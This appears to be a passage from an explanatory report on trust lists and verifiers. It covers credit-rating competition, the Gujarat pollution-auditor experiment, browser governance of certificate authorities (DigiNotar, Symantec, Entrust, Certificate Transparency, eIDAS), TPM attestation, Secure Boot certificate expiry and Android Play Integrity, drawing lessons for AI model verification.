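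Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between companies. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

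Becker and Milbourn doubt that borrowers were simply shopping for lenient agencies. Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued US corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays, so borrowers could not avoid a bad rating from them by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that lower expected profits gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations, as Strausz's model predicts.

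Other evidence is less clear. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the result and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best, and a study in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years.

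Competition between AI verifiers should therefore work best for claims that others can quickly recheck, such as a score on a public test. It is likely to work less well for claims about rare or hidden failures, especially if the model's developer pays for the evaluation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had many competing verifiers. Since 1996, it had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 to carry out at the textile plants that made up most of the factories studied. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

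Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 240 of 473 plants to a control group that went on choosing and paying its own auditors. The other 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

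In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

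Some auditors continued to misreport. In the new system, 39% of particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the independent measurements. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, rechecking and bonuses together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks alone, for example, would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers.

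The old system shows that verification does not always concentrate. It had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and a limit of 15 plants a year per audit team helped keep the market divided. But its reports were so unreliable that the regulator barely used them. The new system kept many auditors and made them more honest by putting one body in charge of assigning them, paying them and rechecking their work. That body would have considerable power in a permanent system, though choosing auditors by lottery would leave it less room for favouritism.

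### Why early trust lists last

Once people rely on a short list of verifiers, the list can survive after the original reasons for it have weakened. Many US financial rules refer to credit ratings, and they count only ratings from agencies approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By 2008 the SEC had approved ten agencies, yet three of them had more than 90% of the market, according to an SEC commissioner's speech quoted by Becker and Milbourn.

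Private lists can matter just as much. Many investors used the Lehman bond index to separate safer bonds from "junk". Fitch dates from 1913, but the index did not count its ratings until July 2005. Before then, a bond counted as junk if either Moody's or S&P rated it as junk. Afterwards the index used the middle of the three ratings, so when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was junk, Fitch's rating decided.

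Changing verifiers is hard because publishers and users both have to switch. Suppose the 1,000 users' software accepts only verifier A, which has vouched for all 500 models, and a better verifier, B, opens. Publishers have no reason to pay B until users' software accepts its certificates, and users gain nothing by adding B until publishers have certificates from it. A user who removes A loses access to all 500 models. Most users will never open the settings, so they keep whatever list of verifiers came with the software.

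The company that supplies the software has much more power, because it can add verifier B for all 1,000 users in a single update. If it removes verifier A, the publishers have to find another verifier or lose their audience.

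## How did web browsers come to govern the certificate authorities?

On the web, browser makers can change everyone's trust list in a single update. They inherited a system in which certificate authorities (CAs) were the trusted parties, and over about 15 years they turned those CAs into something closer to licensees.

### Opening a secure website

Suppose Moonshot sets up a website at a new address and asks a CA for a certificate. The CA checks that Moonshot controls the address, typically by sending it a random string to publish on the site and then looking for the string there. Software on both sides can do this in seconds. The CA then signs a certificate for the address.

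When a developer visits, Moonshot's server sends its certificate and those of any CAs between it and a root. The server also signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the address matches the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the chain of signatures ends at a CA in its root store, the list of CAs it trusts. If a check fails, the developer sees a full-page warning. Otherwise the two computers agree on a key and encrypt everything that follows.

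The certificate shows that whoever holds the key controlled the address, but it shows little about who they are. Some certificates also confirm the owner's legal identity, but these made up under 4% of the 4.55 billion issued in the four weeks to June 19, 2026. The figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), which used data from Cloudflare Radar, a public service that tracks certificates.

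Until 2022, Chrome used the root store of whatever operating system it ran on. With version 105, it began moving to a root store that Google maintains, according to a copy of Google's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's root store on iPhones.

A browser accepts a certificate for any address from any CA on its list. Even if a bank chooses the most careful CA, a thief could steal its customers' passwords by getting a certificate for the bank's address from a careless one. If each of 100 CAs had an independent 1% chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be 63%. Each CA added to the list therefore makes the whole web slightly less safe. Chromium's *Moving Forward, Together* counted more than 2,300 CA certificates that Chrome trusted directly or through a chain, and only about half of them belonged to CAs that certify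 websites.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered its web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the network that held its CA servers on July 1, and issued the first forged certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the forgeries it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. It had missed a forged certificate for Google's websites, and somebody posted that certificate publicly on August 28.

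For weeks an attacker had used that certificate to pose as Google and intercept people's traffic. The investigators could estimate the number of victims because many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Those checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is rough, since several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't make this check.

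The investigators found 531 forged certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines. Some forgeries might have looked identical to genuine certificates, so revoking the known ones was not enough.

By September 2 all the major browsers had removed DigiNotar from their lists, according to Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011), and the requests from Iran had almost stopped. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for most of its websites, held an emergency meeting that night and dropped the company. Over the weekend some local councillors couldn't log in to their webmail.

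Another CA, Comodo, had also issued forged certificates in March 2011, and the DigiNotar intruder left a signature that investigators had seen in that case too. Browsers continued to trust Comodo, which is now the third-largest CA under the name Sectigo. One explanation for the difference is that DigiNotar could not say which certificates it had signed. Another is that removing Comodo would have broken many more websites.

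### What public logs make visible

Seven weeks passed between DigiNotar's first forgery and the public discovery of the Google certificate. Certificate Transparency (CT) aims to shorten that delay by recording certificates in public logs. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency* describes these logs as "append-only", meaning that operators can add entries but not remove them. A CA sends a draft of each certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects website certificates that lack timestamps from logs it recognises. A dishonest CA could still sign a certificate for Google's address, but Chrome would reject it unless the CA had submitted it to a public log, where Google could find it.

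Outsiders can check whether an operator has altered an old entry. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing any entry in this structure, called a Merkle tree, changes the final hash. To prove that one certificate is among a million, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one.

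The claim that a log contains a certificate is therefore self-checking. As with Sigstore's logs, the site's owner still has to watch for certificates that the CA should not have issued. With billions of new certificates a month, most owners would need a monitoring service to do that.

Browser makers also decide which logs their browsers accept. Since June 15, 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to submit each website certificate, before issuing it, to at least one log that Chrome recognises. Anyone could run another log with the same mathematics, but Chrome wouldn't accept its timestamps. Google runs several of the recognised logs itself.

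A place on this list may soon matter more. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) outlines a new kind of certificate designed to withstand quantum computers. A CA signs the top of a tree that may contain millions of certificates, and each site sends its visitors a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, so no CA can issue a certificate without publishing it. Google plans to invite the first participants in early 2027, which will be organisations that had a log Chrome accepted before February 2026. Other CAs will follow once Google has settled the entry requirements.

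Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, points out that browser makers require CT logging but the industry's general rules do not. A CA can therefore issue an unlogged certificate for a mail server, and the domain's owner may never learn of it.

### From emergency to enforcement

DigiNotar's removal was a response to an attack on users. The browser makers removed later CAs for the way they ran their businesses.

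Symantec held about 31% of the certificate market in 2015. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla discussion list drew attention to questionable certificates that Symantec had issued. According to *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017), the company had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security problems for some time. In March, Google announced that the number of suspect certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 (*Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reproduced on ma.ttias.be). Symantec replied that only the 127 were faulty and that they had harmed nobody.

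Google first proposed to accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods, starting with a limit of 33 months. After much public debate, it settled on two cut-off dates in 2018, and it acknowledged that the first was well after the dates that it and Mozilla had originally proposed. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival CA, instead of rebuilding it.

Entrust lost its trusted status without any comparable scandal. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Todd Wilkinson, Entrust's chief executive, told customers that the events had "no security implications", as quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024). But in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), he wrote, "We understand what led us here." By April 2026,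 Mozilla listed two of Entrust's roots under Sectigo and was about to stop accepting them for websites, according to Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026).

Google next withdrew its trust from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited, in general terms, "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year. The affected certificates included some issued in the name of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet.

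Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) defends this strictness and rejects the excuse that a rule violation had no effect on security. Outsiders see a CA's work mostly through incident reports, so a CA that repeatedly breaks small rules, or promises fixes and doesn't make them, gives them reason to doubt the work they can't see.

| CA | Public warning | Cut-off | Certificates issued before the cut-off |
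|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 28, 2011, when the forgery became public | By September 2, 2011 | Stopped working |
| Symantec | July 2017 | April and October 2018 | Owners had to replace them |
| Entrust | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | Worked until they expired |

Removals have become less disruptive since Symantec's, even though the notice period is shorter. Chrome can now limit a removal to certificates whose CT timestamps fall after the cut-off. The timestamp comes from a log, so the CA can't backdate a certificate to get around the rule. Site owners keep their existing certificates until they expire and then go to another CA. Because a removal now disrupts Chrome's users very little, the threat of one is more credible. A company can override Chrome's decision by adding the removed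 root to its own computers, but a public website can't ask its visitors to do so.

### Who writes the rules

Under Chrome's policy, a CA must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google measures value mainly by use, such as how many valid certificates the CA has on the internet and how often Chrome relies on them. Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to CAs and other browser makers, applied this standard to roots that issue only test certificates. The standard is sensible, but it favours large CAs. A small CA can't show much use, yet a break-in there would endanger as many people as one at a large CA, since either could sign a certificate for Google. In *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google also reserves the right to add or remove roots "at its sole discretion".

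CAs on the list accept close supervision. They must undergo an audit every year, answer Google's questions within 14 days and publish a report on every breach of the policy, however minor. A company that buys a CA can't assume Chrome will keep trusting it. A CA also needs Google's approval before it extends its trusted status to another CA. In 2026 the Japanese CA SECOM had to report itself for signing a certificate for another CA without first asking Google.

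CAs hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, which may be why browser makers want evidence beyond audits. Google's plan for quantum-resistant certificates would move from annual audits towards continuous monitoring that anyone can check.

The industry also has a shared rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers write together in the CA/Browser Forum. No member, including Google, can grant exceptions to it, but a browser maker can add its own rules. In 2019 most CAs in the Forum voted against limiting new certificates to about 13 months. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates anyway, and other browser makers followed. The Forum has since voted to cut the limit to 200, then 100 and finally 47 days, according to Encryption Consulting, a security company.

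CAs still have some influence. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, the company planned to retire every root after seven years, but extended the limit to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying how widely devices recognised newer roots.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root store. A website can't choose its visitors' browsers, so it needs a certificate that all the major browsers accept. Each major browser maker therefore has something close to a veto, and the strictest rule tends to apply to everyone. A CA can't get much help from a more lenient browser, as a company borrowing money might from a more lenient credit-rating agency. This protects users from a decline in standards, but it also leaves a CA without an alternative if one browser maker treats it unfairly.

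### The free alternative

Let's Encrypt, a CA run by a nonprofit, began issuing free certificates in late 2015. Before then, even a basic certificate usually cost money and took manual work to install. Let's Encrypt automated the process with an open protocol, ACME, that any CA can use.

TechnologyChecker found that Let's Encrypt issued 54.5% of certificates in Cloudflare Radar's data for the four weeks to June 19, 2026, followed by Google with 13.5%, Sectigo with 11.2% and Amazon with 9.2%. Together, the four issued 88%. Counting certificates inflates the shares of CAs whose certificates expire quickly, since each renewal counts again. However, W3Techs' *Market share quarterly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026), which counts websites, put Let's Encrypt even higher, at 67.4% in May. But TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt's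 share of issuance fell from 63.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 54.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

Let's Encrypt's certificates are free and renew automatically, which makes them hard to compete with. This concentration therefore has a different cause from the natural monopoly in Strausz's model of certification, where a certifier needs high fees to stay honest. Paid CAs have turned to other work, such as checking companies' legal identities, and some now offer to certify AI agents.

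Let's Encrypt also has much less power than its share suggests. If it refused to serve a website, the owner could switch to another free CA, often by changing a few settings. An outage is the greater danger. Let's Encrypt reports that its issuing service went down completely in July 2025. Most certificates now last between 47 and 100 days, so a short outage does little harm, but sites will have less time to spare as the maximum lifetime falls.

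In May 2026 Let's Encrypt, the world's largest CA, chose to halt all certificate issuance. Its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that two of its CA certificates lacked a field required by the rules of a database that browser makers use to track CAs. The certificates on people's websites complied with the rules, but Let's Encrypt still waited until it had changed its systems before it resumed issuing.

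A second lapse that year was a missing statement. From June 15, 2026, Chrome's policy required every CA to declare in its published practices that it follows the latest version of the policy. Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) reports that the organisation was tracking the deadline but missed it. Nobody's security was at risk, but Let's Encrypt still filed an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, added the statement on August 13 and promised a full account by August 24 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Google's own CA had already reported itself for a similar lapse and had emailed some of Let's Encrypt's engineers about it. This is some evidence that Google applies its rules to its own CA, although the people who enforce them also work for Google.

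### Effects on people outside the web

Many CAs in Chrome's root store also certified other things, such as email addresses and people logging in to company systems. Since June 15, 2026, Google has been phasing out roots that serve several purposes. Ristić supports the change because a weakness in one use can affect another. In 2012, for example, attackers exploited a Microsoft certificate system meant for remote access and produced certificates that could sign fake Windows updates. Ristić also suspects that Google wants to change its rules quickly without considering anyone else's needs.

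Each certificate lists its permitted uses. Let's Encrypt's certificates used to allow servers to prove their identity to visitors and clients to prove their identity to servers. *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) announced that the client use would be dropped because of Google's requirements. Let's Encrypt later gave existing users who needed more time until July 8, 2026.

This caused trouble for XMPP, an open standard for chat. Anyone can run an XMPP server, and the servers pass messages to one another much as email servers do. *Upcoming changes to Let's Encrypt and how they affect operators*, by the developers of the XMPP server program Prosody, explains that when one chat server contacts another, it counts as the client for that connection. Common encryption software then rejects its certificate unless the certificate permits client use.

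In March 2026 a chat server failed to identify itself to another, 5222.de, and logged the error "unsupported certificate purpose", according to a discussion among XMPP Service Operators (2026). On the Let's Encrypt Community Forum, another operator wrote that their server couldn't connect to any others after renewing its certificate, and that they had to go back to the old type of certificate.

Better software would have prevented many of these failures. According to Matthew (2026), one of Prosody's developers, Prosody had accepted server-only certificates for at least a decade, while the rival program ejabberd fixed the problem only in 2025. Many operators hadn't updated. Some servers could also fall back on the internet's address system to check each other. In another discussion among XMPP Service Operators (2026), one participant blamed Google's monopoly and another blamed ejabberd. Connections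 broke because of faulty software, but chat operators were also subject to rules written for browsers. Prosody's developers report that an attempt to clarify the relevant internet standard failed to win consensus.

Let's Encrypt recommends private CAs for many uses of client certificates. That works inside a company, but chat servers are run by strangers whose only shared trust list came with their software. They could set up their own root, but somebody would have to run it and decide whom to certify. Larger organisations have more options. Ristić reports that the change affected Microsoft Teams and some Zoom customers, and that DigiCert had been building a separate certificate system with a financial standards body.

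Chrome's rules also affect smaller CAs. On July 10, 2026, Google notified the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional (2026) that its root broke Chrome's rule by also supporting services such as timestamping, and that Chrome would reject new website certificates under that root after September 30. None of the seven CA certificates that broke the rule had ever issued a website certificate. Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed that it would follow Google's policy and had ignored several requests for comments and information, so the removal should not have been a surprise. It decided not to apply for a replacement root and moved its website certificates to DigiCert. The rule was designed to shrink Chrome's list of trusted parties, and it made Firmaprofesional dependent on a larger American CA.

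### Europe's response

The European Union has tried to take back some control through eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. It provides for "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the owner's legal identity. National authorities supervise the CAs that issue them and place those CAs on official trust lists. Browser makers did not have to treat these certificates specially until the EU amended the regulation in 2024. Article 45 now requires browsers to recognise them and display the owner's identity clearly, with a temporary exemption for small new browser companies.

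A companion provision, Article 45a, lets a browser maker reject these certificates only over substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and requires it to explain its decision in writing to the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to reverse the decision. This gives CAs a right to reasons and an outside review, neither of which Google's "sole discretion" guarantees.

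Mozilla and Google objected while the law was under negotiation, and hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against it in 2023. They warned that browsers would have to trust CAs chosen by governments, any of which could vouch for any website. A government could then intercept traffic as the DigiNotar attacker did. They also feared that a ban on additional requirements for qualified certificates would prevent browsers from requiring CT.

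The final text partly addresses them. Its preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure and encrypt connections. On one reading, a browser could secure the connection with an ordinary certificate and use the qualified one only to display the owner's name, without changing its root store. Browser makers could also still respond quickly to another breach like DigiNotar's, since the law lets them act first and give notice afterwards. But they would find it much harder to justify removing a qualified CA for years of broken rules without a known attack, the grounds Google gave in Entrust's case.

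## Who decides which computers count as trustworthy?

Browser makers decide which organisations can vouch for a website. Chip makers, Microsoft and Google have gained a similar say over computers and phones.

Suppose a bank wants to let an employee's laptop into its network only if the laptop is running approved software. The bank can't rely on the laptop's software to report this, because malware could fake the answer. It can instead use attestation, which relies on a report signed by the laptop's hardware. On most PCs that hardware is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and signs records of the computer's start-up. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes the TPM specifications.

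### How a TPM reports on a computer

Every TPM has its own key pair, called the endorsement key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024) requires that the private half never leave the chip. The chip's maker signs a certificate for the public half, so the bank can follow a chain of signatures from the laptop's TPM back to the maker's key. According to Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation*, only some chips have this certificate, and the bank would have to record the other chips' keys itself.

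The bank also depends on the maker's honesty. The chip derives its endorsement key from a secret random number, which the maker may generate in the factory and load into the chip. A maker that kept a copy of that number could imitate the chip perfectly.

The endorsement key identifies the machine, so the TCG advises against signing with it on personal devices. The TPM instead creates a separate attestation key for signing reports, and the bank must check that both keys are in the same chip. The bank encrypts a secret that only the endorsement key can unlock and attaches a fingerprint of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds that attestation key. Encryption Consulting's *What TPM Key Attestation Actually Proves* explains that a correct reply extends the bank's trust from one key to the other without exposing either private key.

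The TPM also has to record what the laptop runs. During start-up, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it. The resulting hash is called a measurement, and the TPM adds it to a platform configuration register (PCR). Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to combine a new measurement with the existing value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

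Here H is a hash function and || joins the two values end to end. Real values are too long to follow by eye, so the example below replaces H with a toy function that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0.

| Start-up step | Measurement | Calculation | New PCR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware, the computer's built-in software, measures its own main code | 31 | 7 × 0 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
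| The firmware measures the loader, which starts the operating system | 58 | 7 × 31 + 58 = 275 | 75 |
| The loader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system | 12 | 7 × 75 + 12 = 537 | 37 |

Suppose an attacker alters the loader, changing its measurement from 58 to 59. The register goes to 76 and then 44. The altered loader can't undo this, because the firmware recorded the loader's measurement before the loader ran, and the register resets only when the computer restarts. The loader could still report a false measurement for the kernel, and with the toy function, a value of 5 would bring the register back to 37. A secure hash function would prevent this.

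When the laptop tries to connect, the bank sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The TPM uses the attestation key to sign the register's value together with the nonce. The laptop sends this signed report, called a quote, to the bank with a log of the individual measurements.

The bank checks the signature on the quote and then the nonce, which shows that the quote is not a recording of an earlier, healthy start-up. It recalculates the register from the log, and if the result matches the 37 in the quote, the log is accurate. It then compares each log entry with the measurements of approved software. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out these steps for equipment such as routers and recommends distrusting a device that fails any of them.

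### Two lists

The bank can't interpret a quote without a list of makers it accepts and a list of software it accepts.

Without the list of makers, an attacker could write a program that imitates a TPM, create keys for it and sign the value 37 whatever software the laptop was running. The signature would be valid, but its certificate would come from a maker the bank had never heard of. Without the list of software, the bank would know that the loader's measurement was 58 but not whether 58 was the approved loader or malware. Seth Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, stressed that a hash can be used to tell programs apart but not to judge whether they are good or bad. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a cloud company's verifier policy similarly, with one half covering approved hardware vendors and the other covering approved code.

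Accepting a maker means trusting more than the chip. The code that takes the first measurement runs before anything could measure it, and if it gives a false result, every later measurement is suspect. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) calls this code the Root of Trust for Measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that a TPM's supplier can't guarantee this code, so the bank also has to trust the company that built the laptop. A thief could also move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, which might then pass as authentic.

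The list of software takes constant work because updates change the measurements, and a running operating system may load thousands of files in an unpredictable order. Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply the correct measurements along with the certificates, since it already knows them for its own products, but they leave the choice to whoever runs the verifier.

A bank that owns its laptops can avoid much of this dependence. It can inspect each machine, install its own keys and ignore the maker's certificates. Nobody outside the bank could then decide which laptops it accepts, though the bank would still have to assume that the chips work as designed. Schoen noted that an owner has no easy way to check a chip for a back door. Two routers can also check each other directly if each carries its own lists. But a website can't inspect computers that belong to strangers, so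 it has to rely on the makers' certificates for its visitors' machines.

### Hiding which machine is which

A laptop that showed its endorsement certificate to every website would be easy to track across sites. The TCG has adopted two ways to prevent this.

One way to hide a laptop's identity from websites is to use a third party called a privacy CA. The laptop shows the privacy CA its endorsement certificate, passes a test by decrypting a secret, and receives a certificate for a new attestation key. Websites see only the new certificate, and the laptop can use a different key for each site. But the privacy CA knows which machine has which key. If it shared its records with a website, or a thief published them, the site could identify the laptop. The privacy CA also has to be online whenever a machine needs a new key, which makes its signing key harder to protect.

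The other method, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), doesn't need this third party. The TPM creates a secret number and proves once to an issuer, which can be the chip's maker, that the TPM is genuine. The issuer then signs the number without seeing it. After that, the TPM can give any website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a number signed by the issuer and reveals nothing else. Even if the issuer and the website compare records, they can't tell which machine gave the proof.

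Full anonymity would be useful to criminals. If a thief extracted f from one broken chip, thousands of fake machines could use it, and each would look like a different genuine one. To limit this Sybil attack, the TPM sends another number with each proof:

N = ζ^f

The TPM calculates N as ζ^f modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to work out f from N. If the base, ζ, is random each time, nobody can link one N to another. A website can instead insist on a base derived from its own name. The same TPM then produces the same N on every visit, so the site can spot one that connects suspiciously often. Another website would see a different N and couldn't link the two. If a stolen f becomes public, any site can calculate ζ^f and reject a TPM whose N matches. A thief who keeps f private and uses it sparingly would probably escape notice.

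A dishonest issuer could also hide identifying marks in the credentials it issues, although this is practical only if nobody ever checks the issuer's behaviour. DAA's larger limit is that websites still need a list of issuers they accept. DAA removes the party that knew everyone's identity, but websites still reject a computer whose maker isn't on the list.

### Microsoft's signature on Linux

A TPM reports what a computer ran and leaves the response to others. Secure Boot acts earlier, when the firmware checks the loader's signature and runs the loader only if the signature leads back to a certificate stored in the computer. This blocks malware that would otherwise take over before the operating system starts.

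Almost every PC comes with Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates. A distributor such as Debian or Red Hat needs Microsoft to sign a small loader, called a shim, before its version of the free operating system Linux can start on an ordinary PC with Secure Boot switched on. The shim uses the distributor's own certificate to check the rest of the system. Hardware makers put the Microsoft certificate that matches the shim's signature into their firmware, according to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*.

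Microsoft signs a distributor's shim only after a public security review. Red Hat credits this review with setting a common standard and letting people install the system they want. The Debian Wiki (2026) describes Microsoft as "a gatekeeper for Linux" and says this arrangement is very unpopular in some quarters.

PC owners can usually avoid depending on Microsoft's signature by installing their own keys or switching off Secure Boot, although Debian's developers advise against switching it off because they consider the protection useful. Most users will do neither, so Microsoft's decisions apply to them through the list that came with the machine.

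The certificates Microsoft created in 2011 expired in stages in 2026. The one that authorises changes to a computer's lists expired on June 24, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). The one behind Linux shims followed on June 27, and the one for Windows on October 19.

Computers kept working after the old certificates expired, because firmware should ignore the dates under the Secure Boot specification. But Microsoft can no longer sign new software with the old keys, so the next security fix to a shim will carry only a signature made with a newer key from 2023. A computer without the matching 2023 certificate will not run it. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in October that Windows machines without the new certificates still start but no longer receive patches for their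 start-up software. Space Daily noted that they also miss later additions to the list of blocked loaders.

Several groups had to work to prevent this, and Microsoft started late. A common rule of thumb is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which would have been around the end of 2018. According to the Debian Wiki, Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing shims with them only in October 2025. Linux distributors then had to prepare shims with both signatures. Red Hat released its versions on June 10, 17 days before the deadline.

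Computer makers had to provide firmware updates. Some HP and Fujitsu machines had failed to start after receiving the new certificates without new firmware, so they needed the firmware first. People with older computers that no longer get updates had to find another way to add the certificates, and some may be unable to.

The change also interfered with attestation. One of the TPM's registers, PCR 7, records which Secure Boot keys a computer accepts, so adding a certificate changes its value. Some companies set up encrypted disks to unlock automatically only when PCR 7 has the expected value. Red Hat warned them to tie the disks to a different register before restarting. Anyone who checked PCR 7 remotely also had to update their list of accepted values.

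Debian's developers complain about poor planning and don't accuse Microsoft of refusing to sign a rival's software. Microsoft has also been slow to withdraw signatures. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) reported that computers had gone on accepting 11 flawed shims, a problem dating back to 2013.

### Google's test for Android phones

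Android is open source, so anyone can build their own version of it. GrapheneOS is a version designed for privacy and security. Its users can have problems with apps that rely on Play Integrity, a Google service that app developers use to check whether to trust a phone.

Elliott and Lynch (2025), who work at Google, explain in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that the company's service checks whether a request comes from an unmodified copy of the app, installed by Google Play on a certified Android device. The developer decides how strict to be. Some apps require only what Google calls basic integrity, and GrapheneOS can run some of these. Others require a Google-certified device running the operating system it was sold with, which excludes GrapheneOS however secure it is.

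GrapheneOS now notifies users when an app uses the service, so they can work out which apps are blocking them. Some users have switched from Authy, an app that generates login codes, to an open-source alternative, and others have considered leaving banks whose apps block them. The project has declined to seek certification on the current terms because it doesn't want to give Google a veto over its features and updates.

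App developers could instead use Android's hardware attestation system, which works much like a TPM's quote. The phone's hardware signs a statement that includes a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS asks developers to add GrapheneOS's keys to the list they accept, and argues that this is a stronger check than Play Integrity. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its proposal shows that the exclusion is a choice, because a developer could require intact hardware and an unmodified system and still accept GrapheneOS.

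Few developers have much reason to use the alternative, which requires them to maintain a list for a small number of users, when Google supplies a finished verdict. Google's software for checking hardware attestations also has Google's root certificates built in. The proposal would reduce Google's role without ending it, because current phones' hardware certificates still lead back to Google.

PC owners can add keys to their own Secure Boot list, but Android phone owners have no such control over Play Integrity. Google decides which devices count as certified, and each app's developer decides whether to require certification.

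According to Elliott and Lynch, apps that use the features of Google's service have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps, and the service's customers include Uber, TikTok and the payments company Stripe. The 80% figure doesn't come from an experiment, so some of the gap may exist because companies that adopt the service also take other precautions.

### The argument over trusted computing

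Critics foresaw much of this when TPMs were new. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that the TCG's design would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He compared a single point of control to making everyone use the same bank or lawyer.

Schoen, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed hardware that kept programs from reading one another's data but objected to attestation, mainly because it treats the computer's owner as a possible attacker. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this workaround, so any company with enough market power could dictate which software its customers used.

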